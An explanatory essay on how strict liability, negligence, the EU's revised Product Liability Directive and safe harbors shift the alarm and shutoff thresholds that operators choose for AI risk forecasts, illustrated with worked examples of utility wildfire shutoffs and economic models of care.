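# How Liability Rules Shift the Alarm and Shutdown Thresholds of Safety-Critical AI Systems

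## Alarm thresholds and the liability rules that bear on them

Many safety systems now use a model to estimate the probability of harm from weather data, a patient's vital signs or a car's camera images. Someone must then set the threshold, which is the probability at which an alarm sounds, a power line is shut off or the car brakes. The right threshold depends on how much loss a false alarm and a missed danger would each cause. An operator's actual choice also depends on which of those losses it expects to bear, and liability law largely determines that.

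Suppose a utility's model gives one power line a 0.5% chance of starting a destructive fire tonight. The utility must decide whether to order a power shutoff, officially called a Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS). A shutoff would remove the risk from that line but leave several thousand homes without electricity, perhaps including one where somebody depends on a ventilator.

### What the 0.5% means

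A forecast is calibrated when harm follows as often as the stated probability implies. Among nights when the model gives a power line a 0.5% chance of starting a fire and the power stays on, about one in 200 should end in a fire. Calibration is hard to check with so few fires. Five are expected in a thousand such nights, but chance could easily produce two or nine, and seven would fit a true rate of 0.5% about as well as a true rate of 1%. Each shutoff also limits the evidence, since nobody finds out whether the line would have started a fire with the power on.

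Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. A model that gave every line its long-run average risk every night would be calibrated but would not help anyone make a decision. Many devices also give only a score, say 0 to 100, which someone has to convert into a probability using past records before the following arithmetic applies.

The operator can make two kinds of error. A miss is harm that occurs because no alarm or shutdown came. A false alarm is an alarm or shutdown when no harm would have occurred without it. With a given model, the operator can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. A lower threshold catches more dangerous situations but also triggers more alarms and shutdowns in harmless ones.

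### The cost-loss rule

Call the probability of harm p, the cost of acting C, and the loss that acting prevents L. If the utility cuts the line it pays C for certain, fire or no fire. If it leaves the power on, it pays nothing on most nights and L on a few, which averages out at p times L. Acting is the cheaper course when

pL > C, or, dividing by L, when p > C/L.

This is the cost-loss rule, and C/L is the best threshold. Suppose the outage costs $2 million, counting spoiled food, closed shops and medical emergencies, and a fire would cost $200 million. The threshold is 2/200, or 1%. If the chance of a fire is 0.5%, the expected fire loss is $1 million, half the cost of the outage, so the utility should leave the line on. Over 200 such nights, it would expect one fire costing $200 million, while 200 shutoffs would cost $400 million.

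If the line ran above a town with a single road out and a fire there would cost $1 billion, the threshold would fall to 0.2% and the same forecast would justify a shutoff. If instead a shutoff in the original case removed only half the danger, because other lines nearby stayed live, L would halve and the threshold would double from 1% to 2%.

On nights when the forecast is exactly 1%, 99 of every 100 shutoffs are false alarms. An operator that follows the rule perfectly will therefore seem overcautious to anyone who counts needless outages. It will also have some fires on nights when it was right to leave the power on. Neither kind of error shows by itself that the threshold was wrong.

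The rule also assumes that C and L are known and that one $200 million fire is exactly as bad as a hundred $2 million outages. A small utility facing bankruptcy, or a town facing destruction, might not treat them as equal. Most importantly, the rule gives the best threshold for everyone only if C and L include everyone's costs. An operator will tend to count the costs it bears itself, and a liability rule moves the threshold by changing those costs.

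### Why a better forecast does not choose the threshold

Engineers show the trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The vertical axis gives the hit rate, the share of dangerous nights on which the operator acts. The horizontal axis gives the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless nights on which it acts. Each threshold corresponds to one point on the curve, and the point for the threshold an operator chooses is its operating point. A forecast no better than chance produces a diagonal line from the bottom left to the top right, and a good forecast produces a curve that bows toward the top left.

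An invented example shows how the curve and the costs fit together. Imagine 100,000 line-nights (one line on one night), of which 100 would end in a fire if the power stayed on. A calibrated model gives 10% on 300 of them, 2% on 1,500, 0.5% on 4,000 and about 0.02% on the rest. With C at $2 million and L at $200 million, three possible thresholds compare like this:

| Threshold | Shutoffs | Misses | False alarms | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Total cost |
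|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 300 | 70 | 270 | 30% | 0.3% | $14.6 billion |
| 1% | 1,800 | 40 | 1,740 | 60% | 1.7% | $11.6 billion |
| 0.3% | 5,800 | 20 | 5,720 | 80% | 5.7% | $15.6 billion |

The 1% threshold costs the least, as the rule predicts, even though it still allows 40 fires and nearly 97% of its shutoffs are unnecessary. Never cutting the power would cost $20 billion.

The same result follows from the shape of the curve. Write H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate and b for the share of nights that are dangerous. The average cost per night is

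b(1 − H)L + bHC + (1 − b)FC,

where the terms stand for misses, justified shutoffs and false alarms. It reaches its minimum where the slope of the ROC curve equals (1 − b)C / [b(L − C)], here about 10. Moving from the 5% threshold to 1% gains 30 points of hit rate for about 1.5 points of false-alarm rate, a slope of roughly 20, so the move pays. Going on to 0.3% gains 20 points for 4, a slope of 5, and it does not.

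A better model for the same nights might assign a probability of 25% to 240 of them, 2% to 1,000, 0.5% to 2,000 and about 0.01% to the rest. At the 1% threshold, misses would fall from 40 to 20, false alarms from 1,740 to 1,160, and the total cost to $6.5 billion. No change of threshold could have reduced both kinds of error with the old model. The best threshold is still 1%, because C and L are unchanged. An operator that ran the new model at 5% would have 40 misses, as many as the old model had at 1%, and would pay about $2 billion more than at 1%. The choice of threshold would be irrelevant only if the model correctly gave every night a probability of 0% or 100%.

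### The liability rules

Tort law, the law of compensation for harm, determines who pays after a fire. Its rules differ in what the injured person has to prove.

Under strict liability, the operator pays for harm it causes, however careful it was. If the utility's line starts the fire, excellent forecasting is no defense. In court, the parties dispute whether the line caused the fire and how much the damage comes to. California reaches a similar result for property damage from utility fires through the doctrine of inverse condemnation.

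Under negligence, the operator pays only if it took less care than the law requires. The best-known statement of that standard is Judge Learned Hand's in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor with nobody aboard. Under Hand's test, an owner who omits a precaution is negligent when the burden of taking it, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, times the gravity of the injury, L (B < PL).

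When the precaution is the shutoff instead of a bargeman, Hand's formula is the same as the cost-loss rule, with B in place of C. A court that applied the formula exactly and counted everyone's costs would find the utility negligent for leaving the line on at a probability of 2%, but not at 0.5%. The due threshold is the highest threshold a court would accept as reasonable care, and in the base example this court would set it at 1%. Real courts seldom do this calculation. They consider industry custom, regulations and expert opinion, and they do so after a fire, so the due threshold an operator faces may be higher or lower than C/L, and the operator may not know which.

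Product liability makes a manufacturer strictly liable for injuries its product causes, but only if the product was defective, meaning less safe than the law requires. The injured person has to prove the defect but not that the manufacturer was careless. Every alarm that works from an imperfect forecast will miss something, so liability for an alarm depends mainly on which misses count as defects. American courts often judge a design by weighing its dangers against the cost of a safer alternative, so Hand's comparison applies here too.

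A safe harbor protects an operator from liability, either fully or by presumption, if it followed an approved plan or standard. Suppose a regulator has approved a utility's plan to shut off power lines when the forecast fire risk reaches 1%, and a fire starts on a night when the forecast is 0.5%. Under a full safe harbor, the victims have no claim against the utility. Under a presumption, the court assumes the utility took enough care unless the victims prove otherwise.

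Several parties may have contributed to one missed danger. The maker designs the model and often ships it with a default threshold. The operator, such as a utility or a hospital, keeps or changes that setting. A professional user, such as a control-room engineer or a doctor, decides how to respond to a warning. The law may apply different rules to them for the same event, such as product liability to the maker and negligence to the hospital and the doctor.

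### Europe's new law on defective software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), explicitly lists software as a product. Under the 1985 directive it replaces, lawyers could dispute whether software was a product. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the new directive, treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers whether the software is on a device or runs in the cloud.

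Under the European Union's directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including whether a product whose very purpose is to prevent damage failed to do so. The recitals give the smoke alarm as an example. An alarm that fails to sound in a fire is therefore evidence of a defect, though the directive does not treat every miss as one. The test is what the public at large may expect, and a warning in the manual that the device misses a certain share of fires cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A product is also not defective merely because a better one exists, so a rival's superior ROC curve does not by itself prove a defect. The directive gives no acceptable miss rate and does not mention the cost of precautions. A court would probably have to consider false alarms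 when judging an alarm's threshold, but how courts will do this won't be clear until the first judgments.

The directive treats the costs of missed alarms and false alarms unequally. It compensates people for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. It does not cover pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from injury or damage. If faulty software leaves a power line live and a house burns, the owner may have a claim against the software's maker. If the same software blacks out a district because of a false alarm, a shopkeeper who loses a day's trade has no claim under the directive. A false alarm that hurts someone can still lead to a claim, for example when a car brakes hard for a shadow and injures a passenger. The maker does not bear all of L either,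 since companies cannot claim for their own losses, such as a burned factory.

The directive helps injured people most by making it easier to prove their case. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a claimant with a plausible case can have the court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. For an alarm, this could include its logs and the tests the manufacturer used to choose the operating point. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. Under the recitals, someone suing over an AI system need not explain the system's specific characteristics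 to qualify for this help. Manufacturers may rebut all of these presumptions.

Breaking a safety rule thus creates a presumption that the product is defective, but complying with the rules does not create a presumption that it is sound. Compliance protects a manufacturer only if it proves that the legal requirement itself caused the defect, which is far narrower protection than a safe harbor. Manufacturers also have a defense for defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific knowledge, but a manufacturer that measured its miss rate before choosing a threshold will have trouble arguing that the misses were undiscoverable. Neither contracts nor national law may cap what the injured person can recover.

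Software makers stay responsible for longer than makers of ordinary goods. A product counts as within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can send updates. During that time, the manufacturer cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared after the sale if the cause was an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety. This rule covers a threshold that a company changes remotely years after installation.

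Operators can also count as manufacturers, because the European Union's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A utility that writes its own shutoff software and uses it commercially may therefore qualify. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small firms, reads the law as leaving those who merely use AI internally outside the manufacturer's role. That reading seems right for tools a firm buys but less certain for tools it builds. A buyer who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then puts it into service also takes on the maker's liability. Where product-safety rules have no test of their own, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and also raises the risk or changes its nature. Moving a hospital alarm setting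 within the range the maker allowed for would probably not be a substantial change, but forcing it far beyond that range might be.

The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but a correction in May 2026 made the start date one day earlier. Older products stay under the 1985 directive unless they are substantially modified. Under the recitals, an update or an AI system's continued learning can count as a substantial modification.

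A directive works through national laws, and an injured person generally cannot rely on it directly against a private company. Many countries will be late in passing those laws. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting the directive into national law. Twelve of the 27 member states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and Januschewsky dates the law's publication to 27 October. Austria had only a ministry's draft five days before the deadline.

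The national versions will differ, although the directive forbids most departures from its text. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the defense that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed softer wording for "excessive difficulties", which could make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumptions. It is unclear whether the directive permits this.

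The directive does not cover services as such, so national law still governs claims against people who use someone else's alarm, such as a claim that a hospital set its monitors badly or that a dispatcher ignored a warning. These claims usually require proof of fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law for such cases, the AI Liability Directive. It would have kept the fault requirement but made claims easier to prove, by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and by creating a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output or its failure to produce one. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

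*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act. One of them wanted it to cover testing and development as well. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, answered that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its general law on AI safety. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist interviewed that month in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), discussed the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain from developer to user. This difficulty has practical consequences for alarms, because the maker's liability no longer depends on fault, while the hospital or utility that chose the setting will usually pay only if someone can prove it chose badly.

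## What economic models predict under strict liability and negligence

Economists have modeled strict liability and negligence for half a century, usually with drivers, railroads or dog owners as examples. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) credits a 1973 article by John Brown with the first formal proofs that liability rules can lead injurers and victims to take the right amount of care. Most of these models assume that whoever takes a precaution also bears the burden of it, as when a driver who slows down loses his own time. A utility that shuts off a power line protects itself from a lawsuit, but its customers bear most of the burden, and this changes several of the textbook results.

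### The operator's private threshold

Suppose the operator bears a share a of the shutdown cost C and a share b of the loss L from a miss. (In the ROC formula b stood for the share of dangerous nights. From here on it has this new meaning.) Cutting the line costs the operator aC, and leaving it on costs the operator bpL on average. Cutting is cheaper for the operator when

bpL > aC, or p > (a/b)(C/L).

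The private threshold is therefore the best threshold, C/L, multiplied by a/b. In the base example ($2 million against $200 million), an operator that bears every cost (a = b = 1) sets a threshold of 1%. An operator that bears 30% of each cost also sets 1%, because the shares cancel, so the threshold is distorted only when a and b differ. Making operators pay more for their misses improves the threshold if b was below a, and worsens it if b was already equal to or greater than a.

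Strict liability for misses raises b to 1 if the operator can pay, but nothing comparable raises a. A household that loses a freezer of food in a needless shutoff seldom sues, and the European directive excludes lost trade. The operator still loses some electricity sales and has to send crews to inspect the lines. If these losses and expenses come to a tenth of C, the operator's threshold is 0.1 × 1%, or 0.1%. When the forecast is 0.5%, it shuts off the line, because a shutoff costs it $200,000 and the expected fire damages are $1 million. Its customers bear the other $1.8 million of the outage's cost.

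In the invented example of 100,000 line-nights, a 0.1% threshold results in 5,800 shutoffs and 20 fires, compared with 1,800 shutoffs and 40 fires at 1%. The lower threshold saves the operator $3.2 billion but costs its customers an extra $7.2 billion in outages, a combined net loss of $4 billion.

Sales also affect a and b when the people at risk are the customers. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, shows that sellers take the right care even without liability if customers know how risky each seller is, since a careless seller would have to charge less. If customers know only the average risk, no seller gains by being safer than the rest, so sellers take less care. People who buy an alarm learn about false alarms much faster than about misses, because they hear every false alarm and most of them never experience a miss. Sales therefore raise a manufacturer's a much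 more than its b, and without liability it would probably set the threshold too high. Strict liability corrects this, but the same rule can overshoot by a factor of ten for a monopoly utility whose customers cannot leave.

### Negligence with a known due threshold

Under a negligence rule, the same operator still bears a tenth of shutdown costs but pays for misses only when it was negligent, and everyone knows that the due threshold is 1%. On a night with a 2% forecast, shutting off the line costs the operator $200,000 and leaving it on costs $4 million in expected damages, so it shuts the line off. On a night with a 0.5% forecast, a shutoff still costs $200,000, but leaving the line on costs nothing because no court would find the operator negligent if a fire started. The operator therefore sets its threshold at exactly 1%. It pays $360 million for its share of the 1,800 shutoffs and nothing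 for the 40 fires.

The result barely depends on a. The operator has no reason to set its threshold below the due threshold as long as shutdowns cost it something, and no reason to set it higher unless its share of a shutdown's cost exceeds the damages it would risk. If a is one tenth, this operator would comply with any due threshold above 0.1%.

The operator's compliance with the court's standard is also a weakness, because the operator will comply just as readily when the standard is bad. Shavell points out that a court applying strict liability only has to measure the loss, while a court applying negligence also has to know what precautions cost and how well they work. For a shutoff, that includes the costs to thousands of households that are not parties to the case. If the court sets the standard at 0.3% instead of 1%, the operator adopts 0.3%, and the total cost in the example rises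 from $11.6 billion to $15.6 billion.

Shavell's 2002 chapters describe a limit to the effect of this kind of error. If the standard is far too strict, a firm will prefer to ignore it and pay for the accidents, so it takes the same care as a strictly liable firm. In his model this is the best level of care because the firm bears the whole cost of its precautions. Here the firm bears a tenth of that cost, so the limit is 0.1%.

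### When the court's standard is uncertain

No court has announced a due threshold of 1% for power lines, or any due threshold for most other alarms. An operator has to guess what judges and juries will accept, and this uncertainty changes its behavior even if the guess is right on average.

The standard analysis is Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, an early version of an article the two economists published as *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986). They assume that the defendant picks a level of risk before knowing where the court will draw the line. For an alarm, this is the threshold. Write D for the expected damage at a given threshold, and F for the probability that the court will find that threshold too high. Both rise as the threshold rises, at rates D′ and F′. An operator at the best threshold then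 gains from a small increase by

(1 − F)D′ − F′D.

The operator will set its threshold too high if this is positive and too low if it is negative. The first term arises because an operator that sometimes wins in court does not bear all of the extra harm from a higher threshold. The second arises because a slightly higher threshold makes the operator slightly more likely to lose and pay for everything, including accidents that would have happened at the best threshold too. Calfee and Craswell show that the second term can be larger than the first even when courts are as likely to be too lenient as too strict.

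Shavell gives an example of the same tendency in which courts sometimes misjudge the defendant's level of care. An accident costs 100. No care leaves a 15% risk, moderate care costs 3 and leaves 10%, and high care costs 5 and leaves 9%. Moderate care is best, with a total cost of 13, compared with 15 for no care and 14 for high care. Courts mistake the level of care by one step in either direction a third of the time, and by two steps 5% of the time. A defendant who takes moderate care has an expected cost of 6.3, counting both care and liability, because a third of the time a court will wrongly find that it took none. High care lowers that expected cost to 5.45, so the defendant takes too much care.

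How far this applies to alarms depends on which harms the operator must pay for when it loses a lawsuit. In the example, 40 fires remain even at the best threshold, and a utility that might have to pay for all of them if a jury faults its threshold has a strong reason to lower it. Calfee and Craswell also consider a rule under which a negligent defendant pays only for the harm that proper care would have avoided. Under that rule the second term disappears, and uncertainty can only lead defendants to take too little care. They note that courts often limit damages in this way when they know exactly what would have happened with proper care, but sometimes impose full damages when they can only estimate the probabilities.

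An AI alarm usually leaves the evidence a court needs to limit damages. If the logged forecast was 0.5% on the night of the fire, the operator can show that a 1% threshold would not have prevented it. Suppose the court judges each night by its forecast, and the operator believes the due threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5% and 1.5%. The operator then cuts the line when pF(p)L exceeds aC, where F(p) is now the probability that the due threshold lies below tonight's forecast. Its threshold is about 1.28%, which is too high, if it bears all shutdown costs, and about 0.65%, which is too low, if it bears a tenth of them. Under a known negligence standard it would choose 1% in both cases, so uncertainty about the standard makes the threshold depend on a again.

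Shavell lists three sources of uncertainty: courts misjudge what the defendant did, people cannot fully control their attention from moment to moment, and nobody can predict where the court will set the standard. A device with a fixed, logged threshold removes much of the doubt about what happened, and software does not tire. The standard remains hard to predict, however, and Shavell expects that problem to matter especially for firms that use new technology.

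### Hindsight, disagreement and untraceable harm

Courts judge a threshold after something has gone wrong. People who know that a fire happened tend to overestimate how likely it was beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A simple model assumes that the court multiplies the true forecast, p, by a number h greater than 1. The court then finds negligence when hp exceeds C/L, so the due threshold falls to C/L divided by h. If C/L is 1% and h is 2, the due threshold falls to 0.5%.

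The operator's response again depends on its share of the shutdown cost. Suppose a court judges each night separately. On a night with a 0.7% forecast, an operator that bears the whole cost of a shutoff would rather face $1.4 million in expected damages than pay $2 million for certain. It keeps its threshold at 1% and accepts that it will sometimes lose in court. An operator that bears a tenth of the cost lowers its threshold to 0.5% to meet the court's standard. If h were 20, the due threshold would be 0.05%, but this operator would stop at 0.1%, the threshold it would choose under strict liability. With enough hindsight, then, a negligence rule leads to the same threshold as strict liability. A logged forecast gives the defense firm evidence, although a jury could still conclude that the model should have given a higher number.

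That kind of dispute can arise without any bias. A utility's model may put tonight's fire risk at 0.5% while the residents' expert puts it at 2%, and with few fires to check against, both may be reasonable. Franzoni (2021), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, finds that precautions follow the injurer's estimate under strict liability and the victim's estimate under negligence. He concludes that negligence is the better rule when the injurer thinks harm more likely than the victim does. When the injurer thinks it less likely, as the utility does here, he favors strict liability with damages above the actual loss. The analysis seems to fit AI forecasts well, since the operator often has a proprietary model that nobody else can run.

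All the calculations so far assume that whoever is liable for a miss will pay for it. But harm from AI systems can be hard to trace, mainly because several firms contribute to one system and its reasoning may be too opaque to reconstruct (Li, Faure and Havu, 2022, *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*). Missed alarms often add a further difficulty, because the claimant has to show that a warning would have helped. Investigators can frequently trace a fire to a particular power line, but it is harder to show that a patient whose monitor stayed silent would have lived if it had sounded.

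If only a fraction q of misses leads to payment, strict liability gives b = q instead of b = 1. When q is a quarter, an operator that bears all shutdown costs raises its threshold from 1% to 4%. An operator that bears a tenth of them raises its threshold from 0.1% to 0.4%, which is closer to the best level of 1%, because paying for too few misses partly offsets bearing too little of the shutdown costs. The two errors would cancel completely if q equaled a. Negligence with a known standard is less sensitive to unpaid misses. The operator that bears a tenth of shutdown costs keeps to the 1% standard until fewer than one miss in ten leads to payment. At one in 20, it would raise its threshold to 2%.

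The traditional remedy is to multiply damages by 1/q, where q is the share of accidents for which the defendant pays. A defendant who pays for one accident in four would then pay four times the harm. Calfee and Craswell show that under an uncertain negligence standard this works only if damages exclude the harm that proper care would not have prevented. If courts award full damages, the right multiplier is always smaller than 1/q, and it is below one where defendants are already too cautious.

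### How much of a risky activity to undertake

A threshold determines how carefully an operator runs its lines. It does not determine how many lines there are, or whether they run through dry forest. Shavell's 1980 article separates these choices into the level of care, x, and the level of activity, y. If each unit of activity causes expected accident losses l(x), and v(x, y) is what the activity is worth to the injurer after paying for care, the total value to everyone is

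v(x, y) − y·l(x).

A strictly liable injurer pays the accident losses, so it maximizes this whole expression. An injurer under negligence takes due care, owes nothing, and maximizes v(x, y) alone. It chooses the right level of care but too much activity.

Shavell's later chapters give an example in which each outing costs the injurer 3 in care and causes 10 in expected harm. The first outing is worth 40 to the injurer, the second another 20 and the third another 9. The third outing should not happen, because its benefit of 9 is less than its total cost of 13, and a strictly liable injurer skips it. Under negligence, the injurer compares the benefit of 9 only with the 3 spent on care, and goes out. In the power example, a utility that keeps to a 1% threshold owes nothing under negligence for 40 fires that cost $8 billion, so it does not consider those fires when deciding whether to build another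 line.

Courts could in principle correct the excessive activity that occurs under negligence by treating it as negligent, but they seldom do. They would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive or how much an industry ought to produce, and Shavell doubts that they know enough. A shutoff is an exception because cutting a line for a night stops the activity for that night, and a court reviews that decision when it compares the forecast with a due threshold. Courts still won't review whether the line should exist. Shavell adds that courts should compensate for excessive activity by requiring somewhat more care than would otherwise be best. For an alarm, this means a due threshold a little below C/L.

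Shavell's conclusion that strict liability leads injurers to make both choices correctly depends on the injurer bearing the full cost of care. A utility that bears a tenth of its outage costs does not meet that condition, as the 0.1% threshold shows. Strict liability also weakens victims' incentives, since homeowners who expect full compensation have less reason to avoid building next to dry brush. A court can refuse compensation to people who take too little care, but that does not affect how many people move there. He proves that no liability rule based on care and harm can lead both sides to the right level of activity, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss.

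The same reasoning covers anything else that courts leave out of the standard, and Shavell's own example is research into safety technology. For an alarm the obvious candidate is the quality of the forecast. With the old and better models from the earlier example, an operator that bears a tenth of shutdown costs would see the following:

| Rule | Model | Threshold | Shutoffs | Misses | Operator pays | Total cost to everyone |
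|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Old | 0.1% | 5,800 | 20 | $5.2 billion | $15.6 billion |
| Strict liability | Better | 0.1% | 3,240 | 10 | $2.6 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Negligence, 1% standard | Old | 1% | 1,800 | 40 | $0.4 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Negligence, 1% standard | Better | 1% | 1,240 | 20 | $0.2 billion | $6.5 billion |

The better model saves the operator about $2.5 billion under strict liability and only $112 million under negligence. If it cost $1 billion to develop, the operator would pay for it under strict liability but not under negligence. The total cost to everyone, including any spending on the model, would then be $9.5 billion under strict liability and $11.6 billion under negligence. Strict liability can therefore produce the better outcome despite its worse threshold, once operators have had time to improve their forecasts. *Punishing Robots*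 (Galasso and Luo, 2019) gets a related result from a simple model in which heavier liability discourages new technologies that are riskier than existing ones but encourages safer ones.

A court could count forecasting as part of due care and call a utility negligent for using an outdated model. Shavell thinks courts will often get such judgments wrong because they have to decide what a research project looked likely to achieve years earlier. He adds that firms may avoid investigating safer designs, because doing so creates evidence that those designs were possible. Similarly, an operator that tests five models and keeps the cheapest creates evidence that it had alternatives.

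American courts rarely apply strict liability to accidents between strangers, outside a few categories such as blasting and wild animals. They generally require that an activity be uncommon as well as dangerous. Shavell (2018) rejects this requirement in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. The requirement matters for automated systems because they may be unusual at first and ordinary a few years later.

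### Crying wolf

The analysis so far has treated the cost of a false alarm as a fixed sum. But when people have to act on alarms, a false one can also make later alarms less effective, because people who hear too many stop responding. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models how penalties for missed danger can lead to such excessive alarms in money laundering enforcement, where banks must report suspicious transfers to the government and face fines if they fail to.

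In the model, a transfer is either legal or laundering. The bank can pay to examine the transfer and get an imperfect signal of which it is. It then decides whether to file a report, which has a small cost. The bank cannot convey how suspicious the transfer looked, so the government learns only whether the bank filed a report. The government then decides how hard to investigate, and fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank did not report. The bank faces no penalty for reporting a legal transfer.

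Suppose, as an illustration, that one transfer in ten is laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. If the bank reports only suspicious-looking transfers, it reports 18% of all transfers, and half of those are laundering. Of the transfers it doesn't report, 1.2% are laundering. The government investigates harder where laundering is more likely. If its chance of uncovering the truth equals the probability of laundering, which is 50% for reported transfers and 1.2% for the others, it catches 45% of all laundering.

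A transfer that looks innocent still has a 1.2% chance of being laundering and, if it is and the bank doesn't report it, the government has a 1.2% chance of finding out. The bank therefore faces a fine for about 15 in 100,000 such transfers it leaves unreported. If a report costs $100, filing is cheaper once the fine exceeds about $672,000, and above that level the bank reports every transfer. A reported transfer then has the same one-in-ten chance of being laundering as any transfer had from the start. The government has to spread its effort evenly, and with the same average effort it catches 10% of laundering instead of 45%, the same share it would catch with no reports.

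Fines can also be too low. If examining a transfer costs another $100, the fine must be at least $108,000 for the bank to examine transfers and report only the suspicious ones. As fines rise from zero, the number of prosecutions rises and then falls back to where it began. Takáts proposes lower fines, a fee for each report, or a period without fines for banks that report well. In the private threshold, a reporting fee raises a and a lower fine reduces b.

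Takáts found American figures that fit his model. Penalties imposed by the agency that collects the reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year after 2001. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999. The agency complained that banks were filing reports regardless of suspicion to protect themselves. These trends are only suggestive, since prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases. Better-controlled evidence from Italy conflicts with this pattern. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after official inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. Pressure to report evidently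 does not always dilute the reports, and Takáts's model predicts dilution only when penalties are excessive.

Takáts suggests that his argument also covers product warnings. A manufacturer can be sued for omitting a warning, while a superfluous one has no obvious victim, so warnings multiply and customers stop reading them. Most AI alarms create the same imbalance, and the nurses, drivers and dispatchers who receive them have limited attention. If they come to ignore half the alarms, each alarm prevents half as much harm on average, which halves L and raises the best threshold to 2%. An operator that responds to misses by lowering the threshold further will make the problem worse.

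Automation also makes reports cheap. The highest fine that does not lead to crying wolf is proportional to the cost of a report, so if that cost fell from $100 to $1, the limit in the example would fall from $672,000 to about $6,700. Takáts warned that cheaper reporting could lead to crying wolf. A device that can sound an alarm at no cost is an extreme case of cheap reporting.

Other assumptions of the model fit AI systems less well. A bank in the model cannot communicate how suspicious it is or prove later what it knew, whereas an AI system can display and store its probability estimate. Hospital staff could then attend to a patient with a 40% risk before one with a 3% risk, even if the manufacturer had set the alarm to sound for both. This helps only if the probabilities are calibrated and the staff have time to read them. Takáts also finds that fines should fall as laundering becomes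 more harmful, because the government will then investigate more and catch more unreported cases. That result has little bearing on fires or cardiac arrests, which people discover whether or not anyone investigates.

The model applies least to automatic shutdowns. A power shutoff can prevent a fire even if no customer believes the forecasts anymore, so false alarms do not make later shutoffs less effective. The harm from a false alarm is the outage itself, which the simple formula with a and b covers.

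## What models predict for safe harbors, damage caps and shared liability

An operator that bears little of the cost of a shutdown will shut down too often under strict liability, and under negligence it can't be sure what a court will accept. Lawmakers can adjust both rules by protecting operators that follow an approved plan, limiting the damages an operator has to pay, or dividing those damages between the company that makes a forecasting model and the people who use it.

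### Safe harbors

In the base example, the best threshold is 1% and the utility bears a tenth of the cost of a shutoff. Suppose a regulator approves a plan with a threshold of 3%, and the law fully protects the utility from liability as long as it follows the plan. On a night with a 2% forecast, a shutoff would cost the utility $200,000. Leaving the line on costs it nothing even if a fire starts, so it leaves the line on, although the expected fire loss is $4 million. At 3%, the utility would lose its protection if it left the line on and would face $6 million in expected damages, so it shuts the line off. Its threshold matches the legal limit exactly, as it does under a known negligence standard. An operator that bore the whole cost of a shutoff would also choose 3%.

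In the example of 100,000 line-nights, this threshold results in 300 shutoffs and 70 fires. The total cost is $14.6 billion, compared with $11.6 billion at 1%. The utility pays $300 million less than it would at 1%, while everyone else loses $3.3 billion more. The utility would choose a lower threshold on its own only if fires cost it more than about $6.7 million each in losses the safe harbor does not cover, such as burned equipment or lost customers.

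The utility also gains little from a better forecast. With the improved model from the earlier example and the same 3% threshold, fires fall from 70 to 40 and the total cost falls by $6.1 billion. The utility itself saves $12 million from 60 fewer shutoffs, compared with about $2.5 billion under strict liability. If the approval covers a particular model, a utility that switches could even lose its protection until the regulator approves the new one. The utility also has no reason to lower its threshold when shutoffs get cheaper. New switches that let crews isolate a single street might halve both C and the best threshold, but the protected threshold would remain 3% until the regulator revised the plan.

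Even so, the 3% safe harbor does better here than strict liability, under which the same utility would choose 0.1% at a total cost of $15.6 billion. With the better model, the total cost is about $8.5 billion under either rule, but only strict liability gives the utility much reason to buy that model.

A well-chosen safe harbor also removes the uncertainty that leads to defensive shutdowns. A safe harbor at 1% would raise this utility's threshold from about 0.65%, its choice under an uncertain court standard, to 1%, because the utility would not be liable for fires on nights with lower forecasts. A regulator can also count harms that no plaintiff brings to court, such as the $1.8 million that each shutoff costs customers. The regulator sets the threshold before anyone knows which nights will bring fires, which limits hindsight bias. But it needs the same estimates of C and L as a court, and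 the 3% example shows what happens if it gets them wrong.

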